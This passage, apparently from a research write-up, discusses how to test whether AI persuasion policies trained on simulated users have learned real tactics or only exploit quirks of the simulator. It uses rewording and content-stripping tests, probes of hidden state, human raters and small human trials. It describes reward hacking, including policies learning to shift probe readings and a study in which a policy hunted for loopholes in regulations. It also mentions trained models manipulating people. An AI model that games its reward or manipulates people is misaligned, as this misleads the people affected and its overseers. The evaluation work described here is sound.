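| A quirk of the scoring model | Remains | Disappears | Disappears |

The unrelated simulators should come from different model families, and at least one should work on a different principle, such as Moore and colleagues' persuadee, which stores its beliefs in a Bayesian network. Researchers should test throughout training, because a single test at step 600 would have measured the low-temperature LOGIGEN agent near its best performance.

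Having another model reword the policy's messages without changing their content is an easy test that can expose a dependence on particular phrases. A tactic that relies on a human weakness should mostly still work after the rewording. The reverse test keeps the form and removes the content, for example by replacing a prosecutor's evidence with "the seventh exhibit settles the matter". If the simulated juror is still convinced, an artifact of the simulator is likely, though not certain, because people sometimes give way to confident nonsense too. Moore and colleagues' deliberately naive persuader, which moved a prompted language model in the intended direction, serves the same purpose. They also had a control group of people discuss an unrelated topic, such as whether dogs are better than cats, before rating the claim again. The same control with simulated users would measure how far their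 answers drift without persuasion.

Inspecting the simulated user's hidden state can show what a tactic changed. If the user is built from equations, researchers can see whether a message altered the user's taste or only produced a click. If the user is a Bayesian network, a message that gives them a reason to change their mind should shift some of the supporting beliefs as well as the final answer. If the user is a language model, researchers can read its internal probabilities for different answers, as *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* does. Such readings are a safer check if they're kept out of the reward, because a policy trained on them can learn to shift them too.

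In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) had a policy look for loopholes in simulated regulations, with another language model as the simulator. When they gave the policy pairs of plans, it could not reliably predict which one the simulator would score higher. They take this as evidence that it was exploiting the regulations and not the simulator's preferences. But training can also instil a habit that a model cannot recognise, as it did with the prosecutors who came to believe some of the things they had made up.

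Human raters can help by reading the transcripts. Liu and colleagues had two people judge whether 100 of the policy's strategies matched known loopholes, and a third person settled disagreements. The scoring model agreed with the final human verdict on 93, while the first two people agreed with each other on 83. Raters can also flag lines that no real customer or juror would say or accept. They are less able to judge whether a tactic would have worked on them, since reading an argument is different from being its target.

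Testing this takes a trial with people, which can be fairly small. Suh and colleagues had at least 90 participants for each pair of assistants, and with five or more choices per person they measured win rates to within about four percentage points. If shifts in belief on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25, about 100 people in each group would be enough to detect a difference of 10 points by the usual statistical standards. Participants should know that the chatbot may try to influence them, the belief should be harmless, and the researchers should explain the tactic afterwards. A warning may weaken tactics that depend on going unnoticed, so a null result would not show that those tactics fail on people who haven't been warned.

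A smaller study could ask people about simulated versions of themselves. Kim and colleagues had 16 programmers read replays of their own past sessions with three new agents, and 14 changed how they ranked the agents. In a manipulation test, participants could read where their simulated version gave in and say whether they would have done the same.
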